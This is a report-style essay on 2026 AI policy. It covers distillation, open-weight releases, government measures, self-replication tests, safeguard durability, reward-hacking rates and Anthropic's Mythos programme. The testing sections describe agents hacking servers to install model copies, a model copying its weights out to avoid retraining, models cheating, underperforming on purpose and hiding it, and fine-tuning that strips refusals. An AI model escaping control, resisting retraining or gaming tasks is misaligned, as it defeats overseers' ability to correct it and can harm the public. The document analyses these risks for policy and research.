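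Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation improves a model. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the other company's answers, and comparing the results. The available opinions come from people with something at stake. The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes that it can't make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them within a few months of them. Kratsios suggested that the abilities gained this way might not last once American companies got better at stopping the practice.

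An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. It cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and a model trained to imitate good answers should do especially well on that test. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation from everything else Chinese companies did over those years.

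Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide better evidence of how much it helps Chinese companies. In October 2026 Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning and to use older models to get at newer ones (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If the defences work and distillation is as important as the agencies say, Chinese models should fall further behind. If the gap doesn't grow, either the defences don't work well or the companies needed distillation less than the agencies think. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, which was too soon after the change to show its effect.

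Some of the copied abilities will probably end up with the Chinese state. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that researchers linked to the Chinese army and defence industry had written many of the Chinese papers on distillation, and that people had used distilled models, or proposed using them, for surveillance and military operations. Published papers are better evidence of interest than of use, but an army has even less reason than a company to share its results.

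### Why control doesn't pass to the distilled model

A rival that trains a model on a controlled model's answers doesn't get the lab's monitors or permission limits, and neither does a thief who copies the weights. The rival also can't rely on the red team's estimate of how often the original could get past its safeguards, because that estimate applied to a different model in a different setting.

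Distillation can copy a model's refusals, but only if the rival keeps examples of them in its training data. A developer who wants programming skill will mostly collect answers about programming, and Kratsios warned in his memo that distillation can strip out a model's guardrails.

Whether hidden aims carry over is harder to say. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model an odd trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model. Companies usually start from their own base models, so a schemer's aims probably wouldn't spread to a rival's model this way. The rival's model would still copy any bad habits visible in the schemer's answers, but a careful schemer would show few.

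Distillation is a milder problem for control than theft, because the rival's model has less ability and isn't a copy that would share the original's aims. But the rival's model could still do serious harm if it gains enough of the original's ability.

A lab can slow distillation. The agencies recommend that companies limit how fast customers can send requests, share information about suspicious accounts, and secretly give worse answers to customers they suspect. SecureWorld points out that the last measure could also affect honest customers who use the model heavily. Competing companies have no established way to share information about suspicious accounts. A lab can prevent distillation completely only by not selling access, which few companies that depend on customers could afford for long.

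### Kimi K3 and the releases after it

The developers of all the leading open-weight models of 2026 chose to publish them, although leaks, thefts and distillation get a lot of attention. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July. Until then, people could use K3 only through Moonshot, which could still have decided not to release the weights, but nobody has been able to withdraw them since. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliable K3 was in ordinary work.

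K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The file fits on an external hard drive, but holding the model in memory would take about 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, unless someone compresses it. So K3's release mainly enabled companies, universities and well-funded criminals to run uncontrolled copies, and few hobbyists could run the full model at home.

By 1 December, Z.ai, Moonshot and Amazon had all published further models. An American lab with perfect security could not have stopped any of these releases, though it might have weakened the Chinese ones somewhat by preventing distillation.

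### The case for open weights

K3's success led officials in Washington to consider making Chinese models harder to use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the options in mid-July included limits on government purchases, security warnings and pressure from regulators. The year before, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from using the labs' technology without a licence.

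The industry objected quickly. On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Alexander described, which urged the government not to restrict open weights. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had joined by 27 July. Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed.

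Much of the letter is about business. Open weights let a small company use a good model without paying the leading labs' prices for every task or depending on one supplier that might raise them. The signatories admit that nobody can take back released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is a good example of defenders needing such models, because it used GLM 5.2 after commercial models had refused to help.

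The letter's most serious argument is about concentration. If a few closed models do much of a country's work, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may be unable to tell when one has been breached or has gone wrong. Misalignment makes this worse than the letter suggests, because a closed model with hidden aims could be working for thousands of companies at once while only its developer could examine it. Whoever ran the developer, honestly or not, would also have power that nobody outside could check.

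On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order showed how much customers of closed models depend on decisions made elsewhere. Nobody could switch off K3 for a company running it on its own machines. That is a big advantage for the company, but it would be a disaster if K3 turned out to be dangerous.

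Open weights also only partly reduce the concentration of power. Outsiders can study an open model and use it to avoid depending on one supplier, but it doesn't give them much power over the companies with the largest datacentres.

An article in the law journal Just Security claims that shutting down open-weight development in America probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments and universities can't train a leading model, so they will adapt whichever good one they can download. This is a strong argument against a ban by America alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that includes China.

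### The case for limits

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, which would be a danger whether or not anyone published the weights. The worst case might be a model trained in secret and given only to an army.

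His other fear is misuse and misaligned models. He accepts that open weights may be riskier in this respect, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about it, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

That is right about misuse, but less convincing about misalignment, since honest companies can have uncontrolled copies too. A ban on business use would remove some of those copies, but it would be a weak measure because companies in every other country could keep running them.

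Amodei wants three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even a vaccine programme as fast as the one for COVID would take years to protect people. The letter's comparison with open-source software doesn't resolve this concern, because the public can't be protected from a new virus the way software can be patched.

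Critics suspected Anthropic, which sells closed models, of a commercial motive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that limits might favour the large AI companies without keeping advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. But many of the letter's signatories would themselves profit from open weights, including Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run them.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander calls Amodei's support for open models without dangerous abilities ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By late September, Anthropic was already warning that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks. So although Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category, the tests he wants might well block the best open models.

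David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the proposal for tests. He warned that "a DMV for AI" (after the American offices that issue driving licences) would delay models in long queues and handicap American companies, because China wouldn't adopt the same rules (Fortune, 2026). Amodei agrees that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might join in at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt it too. Tests before release are less promising for scheming than for weapons, because a scheming model would try to pass.

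A writer in Tech Policy Press took a middle position. He thought a ban was a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everybody else. This seems the most reasonable position of the summer, though it leaves the hardest case unsolved. If a developer can't make a model's risks acceptable while its weights are public, it can comply only by not publishing them.

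### What the two governments did

The US government has talked about restricting Chinese models but hasn't done it. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that steal through distillation. In August, though, the government was leaving open-weight models out of its safety review of new AI, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). It also left them off a list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

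By November officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, names Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's model Qwen for customer service. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. American policy has therefore been stricter with closed models than with open ones, even though a developer can monitor and withdraw a closed model and nobody can do that with an open one.

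On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, AsiaOne reported. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives new open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

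On paper this hardly affects releases like K3. But a government that can grant even a simple licence can usually refuse it. If the final rules keep this procedure, Beijing will have a way to stop a Chinese company from publishing a particular model. It might do so to protect an advantage over America as easily as to prevent a disaster. The United States once had a rule with a similar exception. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

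### Whether anyone could stop releases worldwide

Dickson's essay on open models, written early in 2025, names four obstacles to restricting them. One is that the restriction would have to be worldwide, because otherwise people would keep using open models wherever they were legal, and companies based elsewhere would set up subsidiaries there. Dickson thought that at least America, the European Union, China and Russia would have to agree.

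In 2026 neither America nor China wanted such a restriction, so the obstacle remains, though it is a bit smaller than Dickson suggested. Nearly all of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and most of the rest from American ones, so an agreement between the two governments would cover almost every important release for the next few years. China's draft rules outline how it could enforce its part. The two governments mainly lack the will, and a serious accident could change that faster than it could produce a treaty among dozens of countries.

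Dickson also argued that governments would have too little time, because they would have to agree on the restriction and start enforcing it before an open model caught up with a dangerous closed one. That lag was then under a year. The argument has held up very well. Four months passed between K3's announcement and the report about disclosure, which is about as long as the current lag. In that time Washington restricted nothing, while Z.ai and Moonshot published better models. The June order to Anthropic shows that a government can act overnight, but it applied to a single company on the government's own territory.

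Leaks are the weakest of the obstacles Dickson raises to restricting open weights. He expected that if labs stopped publishing weights, people would leak them anyway, citing LLaMA. But Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers outside the company, and Dickson admitted that a similar leak would be much less likely if the law kept labs from sharing weights. A leak would also release only one model, while today anyone can choose from several new ones every few months. A restriction that occasionally failed could therefore still add considerably to the average lag before comparable weights spread.

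The last obstacle Dickson describes is enforcement against people who already have the weights. Governments have failed to stamp out pirated films, and even child abuse images remain widely available despite severe penalties. To keep nearly everyone from using open models, he thought, a government would need extreme penalties and surveillance that the public would never accept unless a catastrophe came first. The American government is far from imposing such measures, since it hesitates even to make Airbnb put a notice on its website.

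How much that matters depends on the danger. If one copy can help someone make a pandemic virus, enforcement has to reach almost every copy, and Dickson is right that it can't. But an AI trying to gain power would need many copies and a lot of chips, which are easier to find than a file on a hard drive. Governments could watch large datacentres without searching people's homes. Restricting new releases would also be worthwhile even if nobody enforced the restriction against old ones, because publicly available models would improve more slowly.

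A worldwide restriction on future releases looks possible in principle, but very unlikely to arrive before someone publishes a model comparable to the first dangerous one. A lab planning for the next year or two should assume that such a model will be published unless an accident changes governments' minds.

### Which routes would end a lead soonest

| Route | When it could end a lead | Who gains | What better lab security could do |
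|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak of the weights | Within days, even before the lab announces the model | Everyone with enough chips | Prevent most leaks |
| Theft of the weights | Within days, possibly without the lab knowing | The thief | Stop criminals and most insiders now, and the best state hackers only after years of work |
| Publication by the leader | On the day of release | Everyone with enough chips | Nothing, since the developer chooses it |
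| Distillation | Probably some months after the lab starts selling access, and only in part | A rival, and everyone if the rival publishes | Slow it down |
| A rival's own research | Usually several months or longer | The rival, and everyone if it publishes | Keep secrets that would speed it up |

A leak would reduce the lab's lead over the public more than a theft would, but a thief with many chips could be the more dangerous rival. If the lab published the weights itself, that would end its lead as completely as a leak, but this is the easiest route to avoid. Distillation and research are slower, and in practice they go together, since a company that collects answers from a leading lab's model still has to train a good model of its own.

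Security therefore works best against the fastest routes, which makes it worth paying for even if a rival will publish something similar in a few months. If a model's weights are stolen in its first week, the lab loses all the time it would have had to prepare before a rival caught up. But most people have got their models through routes that security can't close. Better security at Meta would have stopped the LLaMA leak. Better security at Anthropic could have delayed Kimi K3 only to the extent that Moonshot depended on Claude's answers, which nobody has measured.

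## Tests of what a copy outside a lab could do

The danger an uncontrolled copy adds depends partly on whether the model can survive and spread by itself, and partly on how it behaves after its new owner alters it or stops paying attention. Researchers have tested both, mostly in conditions much easier than the real world.

### What a rogue population would need

In November 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that people would have to disable every copy to stop such agents.

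Running costs limit which models could operate this way. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a common AI chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, so a model that fits on one would cost about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips. The same figures imply a rent of $2.50 to $4 an hour for each newer H100 chip, so running one copy would cost roughly $440,000 to $700,000 a year. A small rogue model could cover its rent with petty fraud or a little freelance programming, but one of K3's size would need the income of a successful small business. It could also avoid rent by taking over other people's machines, but only until the owners noticed.

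In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the separate skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

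The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a computer and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

### From separate skills to a whole chain

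Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the stages together. They told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
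| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The closed models installed copies of Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into an easy target and install a large model, not whether it could copy its own weights out of Anthropic.

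Qwen3.6-27B appears to match GPT-5.4, but with so few runs either model's true rate could be from about 20% to nearly 50%. The set-ups also differed, because the open models had to hand the second half of the job to another agent, and the larger Qwen failed most often at that point. The improvement between generations is more convincing because it appears in all three families. An earlier small Qwen model never succeeded, while its successor with the same number of parameters succeeded in 13% of runs.

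The copies could also spread further. Given one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B broke into three more machines, with each copy attacking the next machine. The four machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

A rogue population grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. The larger Qwen's success rate fell to 6% by the third link of the chain. At that rate a copy would need to try about 17 suitable machines to replace itself, compared with three at a rate of 33%. There might be time for this. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. (A company whose expensive AI chips suddenly became busy might notice sooner.)

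In 2025 models struggled to install a copy at all. The best models of 2026 can do that on an easy target, so the main bottleneck is now probably finding enough machines and keeping them. A target needs enough AI chips to run the model, an internet connection and a flaw that the model can exploit, and few servers have all three. Air and colleagues told the agents which server to attack and had nobody try to remove the copies, so they didn't test whether a model could find targets by itself or keep its copies running.

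Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that current models are so large that one spreading covertly would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less confident, because AI companies routinely move large model files and run models on busy servers. Both are probably right about different models. A model as big as K3 would be hard to hide, while Qwen3.6-27B can run on a powerful home computer. For now, the models that could spread most easily are also the least capable.

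Hintze also considers whether such a population could evolve. A model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, so selection cannot improve its descendants. It could train a new model, but Hintze found that transferring part of even a very small language model's knowledge took billions of tokens and days of computing. This is currently impractical for a large model. An escaped population would therefore fall further behind the labs each month unless it found a way to fine-tune itself or switched to newer open weights.

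Few models seem disposed to replicate themselves. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but attempts are common under special conditions. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise. A model's own disposition matters less when its weights are open, because a criminal or a hostile state can tell it to spread.

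Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped that requirement. OpenAI has moved autonomous replication to a research category that doesn't affect releases. Both decisions have been harder to defend since Opus 4.6.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning usually takes dozens of steps (small adjustments of the weights) to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests or forget a dangerous subject. Developers of new defences often report that these withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred steps, a figure the *Singapore Consensus* also gives. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

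Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising alternative. Casper and colleagues cite filtered models that resisted thousands of steps of further training, and one filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook.

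Thousands of steps may also take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle would then be collecting the missing material, and nobody knows how hard that is.

Results are also mixed for biological models, which learn from data such as protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* assesses filtering less favorably, reporting that fine-tuning can rapidly recover the excluded knowledge in some cases.

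A developer could instead publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so nobody could run it without the developer's help. This would preserve some control but slow the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in small models.

Closed models have weak safeguards too, and AISI has found a way around those of every system it has tested. But the developers of closed models can keep improving their safeguards. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's protection against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat that of another model released six months later.

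### Whether good aims are as easy to remove

The good aims that alignment training is meant to give a model matter more for loss of control than its refusals do, but there is little direct evidence about how well those aims survive fine-tuning.

The closest evidence comes from filtering training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science from the data can protect a model durably, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or refusing harmful requests, does not. Good aims are more like a tendency than a body of knowledge, so someone could probably train them away about as easily as refusals.

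Criminals remove a model's refusals because refusals get in their way, but hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its own user. The greater danger is that people will damage a model's good aims by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. A company that rewards its copy for finishing tasks might also teach it to cheat. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

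Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a model's honesty survives changes made outside a lab. They could remove the refusals from one copy of a well-behaved open model, give another copy some ordinary business training, and compare how often each lies or sabotages its work. If honesty survived both changes, a thief who stole an aligned model would be much less likely to lose control of it. If ordinary training eroded honesty, even an aligned model could become dangerous when trained by people who meant no harm.

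### How often open and closed models cheat

Many models misbehave before anyone has altered them. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often 20 models reward hack, meaning they get credit for a task without doing it properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

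| Models | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
| Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Open | Among the worst, but below 50.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The open models did badly, but two closed models did worse, so keeping the weights private doesn't make a model behave well. The developer's effort probably matters more. AISI found something similar for safeguards against misuse, where general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

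Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that appeared to succeed. All but one of the models cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models on similar work, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Robert Wiblin quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score on Gray Swan's test, but that test measures cheating on ordinary tasks and may not predict behaviour in a hacking exercise.

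It is also uncertain whether small cheats predict scheming. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that they are a bad sign for higher-stakes situations. That is plausible, but a competent schemer would also score low on a test for small cheats.

Weaker models are less able to do harm, which is a real but temporary protection, but nothing here suggests that they are less inclined to do it. They may also be worse at concealing it, though AISI found that even open models several generations behind the best could subtly underperform when told to. Concealment matters only if somebody is looking. Kouremetis found that strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose for four models. A careless user may not give such instructions, let alone monitor the model.

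### One strong copy or a thousand weak ones

Control inside a lab might prevent one copy of a leading model from escaping, but it can't restrain thousands of weaker copies that other people run with little care. Whether the one escaped copy or the many weaker ones would be worse depends on how long and difficult the harmful plan is.

Suppose a strong model succeeds at each step of a plan 95% of the time, a weaker one succeeds 80% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. These numbers are invented to show how the comparison changes with the length of the plan.

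| Steps in the plan | One strong copy succeeds | One weak copy succeeds | At least one of 1,000 weak copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 11% | Almost certain |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.001% | 1.4% |

The thousand weak copies are much more dangerous than the single strong copy for short plans, such as breaking into a badly defended company, but the strong copy is much more dangerous for long ones, such as gaining lasting power while people try to stop it. Control inside a lab therefore helps most against long plans and adds little protection against harms that weaker models can already cause.

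In most cases, the table overestimates the weak copies. Copies of the same model tend to get stuck at the same step, so a thousand attempts are only as likely to produce a success as a far smaller number of independent ones. Careless users' copies are also working on different tasks, mostly answering customers or writing code, and when they cheat they cause many small problems rather than one catastrophe. They would pursue a common plan only if someone told them to or if training had given them the same hidden aim.

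If the copies did have a common aim, they might work together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated in the Hugging Face incident reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But those agents came from a leading lab and shared a message board, whereas copies scattered among strangers would first have to find each other.

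When Air and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to set up copies of Qwen on machines it had broken into, it usually succeeded. An escaped frontier model that couldn't run many copies of itself could likewise download free open-weight models and use them for routine work, keeping the difficult decisions for itself. The better the open models are, the more useful they would be to it, so the spread of weaker weights gives a lab an extra reason to stop its own best model from escaping.

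## What happened in 2026 when labs kept strong models in-house

Two sets of events in 2026 showed what labs can and can't achieve by keeping some of their strongest models from the public. In April, Anthropic withheld a model unusually good at hacking and gave defenders access to it, so that they would have time to prepare before similar models spread. In July, AI agents in two separate tests acted against outsiders, before anyone could download a model as good at hacking.

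### Lending Mythos Preview to defenders

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it didn't plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

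Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave model access to 11 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might not take care to deploy them safely. It also said that securing the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

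In June, about 150 more organisations joined, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries and included energy, water and healthcare providers. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme to security professionals who could prove their work was legitimate. So for the first six months, at most a few hundred organisations could use the model, and everyone else depended on them to fix the software they all used.

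### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in a first update that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count comes from a survey of some of the partners, so outsiders can't easily check it, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

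The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
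| Findings that maintainers received, some without review | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they had been sent. Many of them are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic warns that patches lag behind reports. But seven months after the launch, slow reporting can't explain all of the shortfall. The figure also counts flaws as patched even if users haven't installed the patch and are still exposed.

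Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. That was 15 more than in early September, although the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in that time. Anthropic's own figure is higher but still small, and it includes fixes that maintainers made without a public notice, which may explain part of the difference.

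Some of the reports were also wrong. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of the 45 reports he got from Anthropic. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so curl may be unusual, or Anthropic may have passed on much weaker findings once it started sending reports that nobody had reviewed. Either way, maintainers who already had too many reports to check now had to do this checking as well.

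Companies did better with their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report and agree to a fix.

Defenders used the preparation window unevenly. Large companies with their own security staff benefited greatly, while much of the open-source software that everyone relies on stayed unrepaired. In Commey's formula for the window, how fast defenders finish is what matters, and finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't check and fix them faster too. More paid maintainers would probably have done more good than a few extra months of secrecy.

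### How long the window lasted

OpenAI had a model comparable to Mythos Preview on sale within about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI published tests in which GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was generally available. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company, though nobody was defending the network (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

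AISI concluded that the gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). It thought this ability increasingly came as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If that is right, every leading lab's models will gain it whether or not the lab intends it, and one lab can't delay its spread for long by being careful.

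GPT-5.5 didn't close the window completely because every copy ran on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker had to get past the company's safeguards and risked losing the account. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly closed it. Its weights are open, so people can run it without either obstacle, and it scored only slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's security index. It was in use by 21 August, four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By December 2026, an open-weight model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking. The general scores of newer open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show how well they hack.

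This was sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June it thought such abilities might become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. GLM-5.3 came less than three months later.

### Lambert's case against alarm

The week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in Interconnects, his newsletter about AI models. He thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the model by treating one specific danger as an argument against open weights in general. People had raised similar alarms when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both had passed. He estimated that open models took six to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's ability, and called this delay a blessing because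 it left time to watch the most capable models while open ones still flourished.

He also expected cost to limit the damage. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 advanced chips and $10,000 a day to run. He thought it would give the best attackers better tools, but would be out of reach for most teenagers with an internet connection. He didn't want the security of the world's infrastructure to depend on one private company's judgement.

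Lambert acknowledged that he didn't know how much special training had gone into Mythos Preview, or how much defenders could repair with a few months of private access. He conceded that models' hacking ability might make releasing weights morally doubtful, and said the danger was far more tangible than the one people had feared from GPT-4.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which weakly supports Lambert's view that the alarm was exaggerated. The support is weak because the flaws most useful to an attacker may be unpublished. Lambert also seems to have underestimated how soon open-weight models would catch up. He wrote in another Interconnects piece that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026, but GLM-5.3 came very close by August. The cost of running a model may not protect people much. AISI's full-length simulated attacks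 with GLM-5.2 cost only about $46 each, and an attacker can rent machines for one job rather than a whole day.

### Why alignment needs a different kind of window

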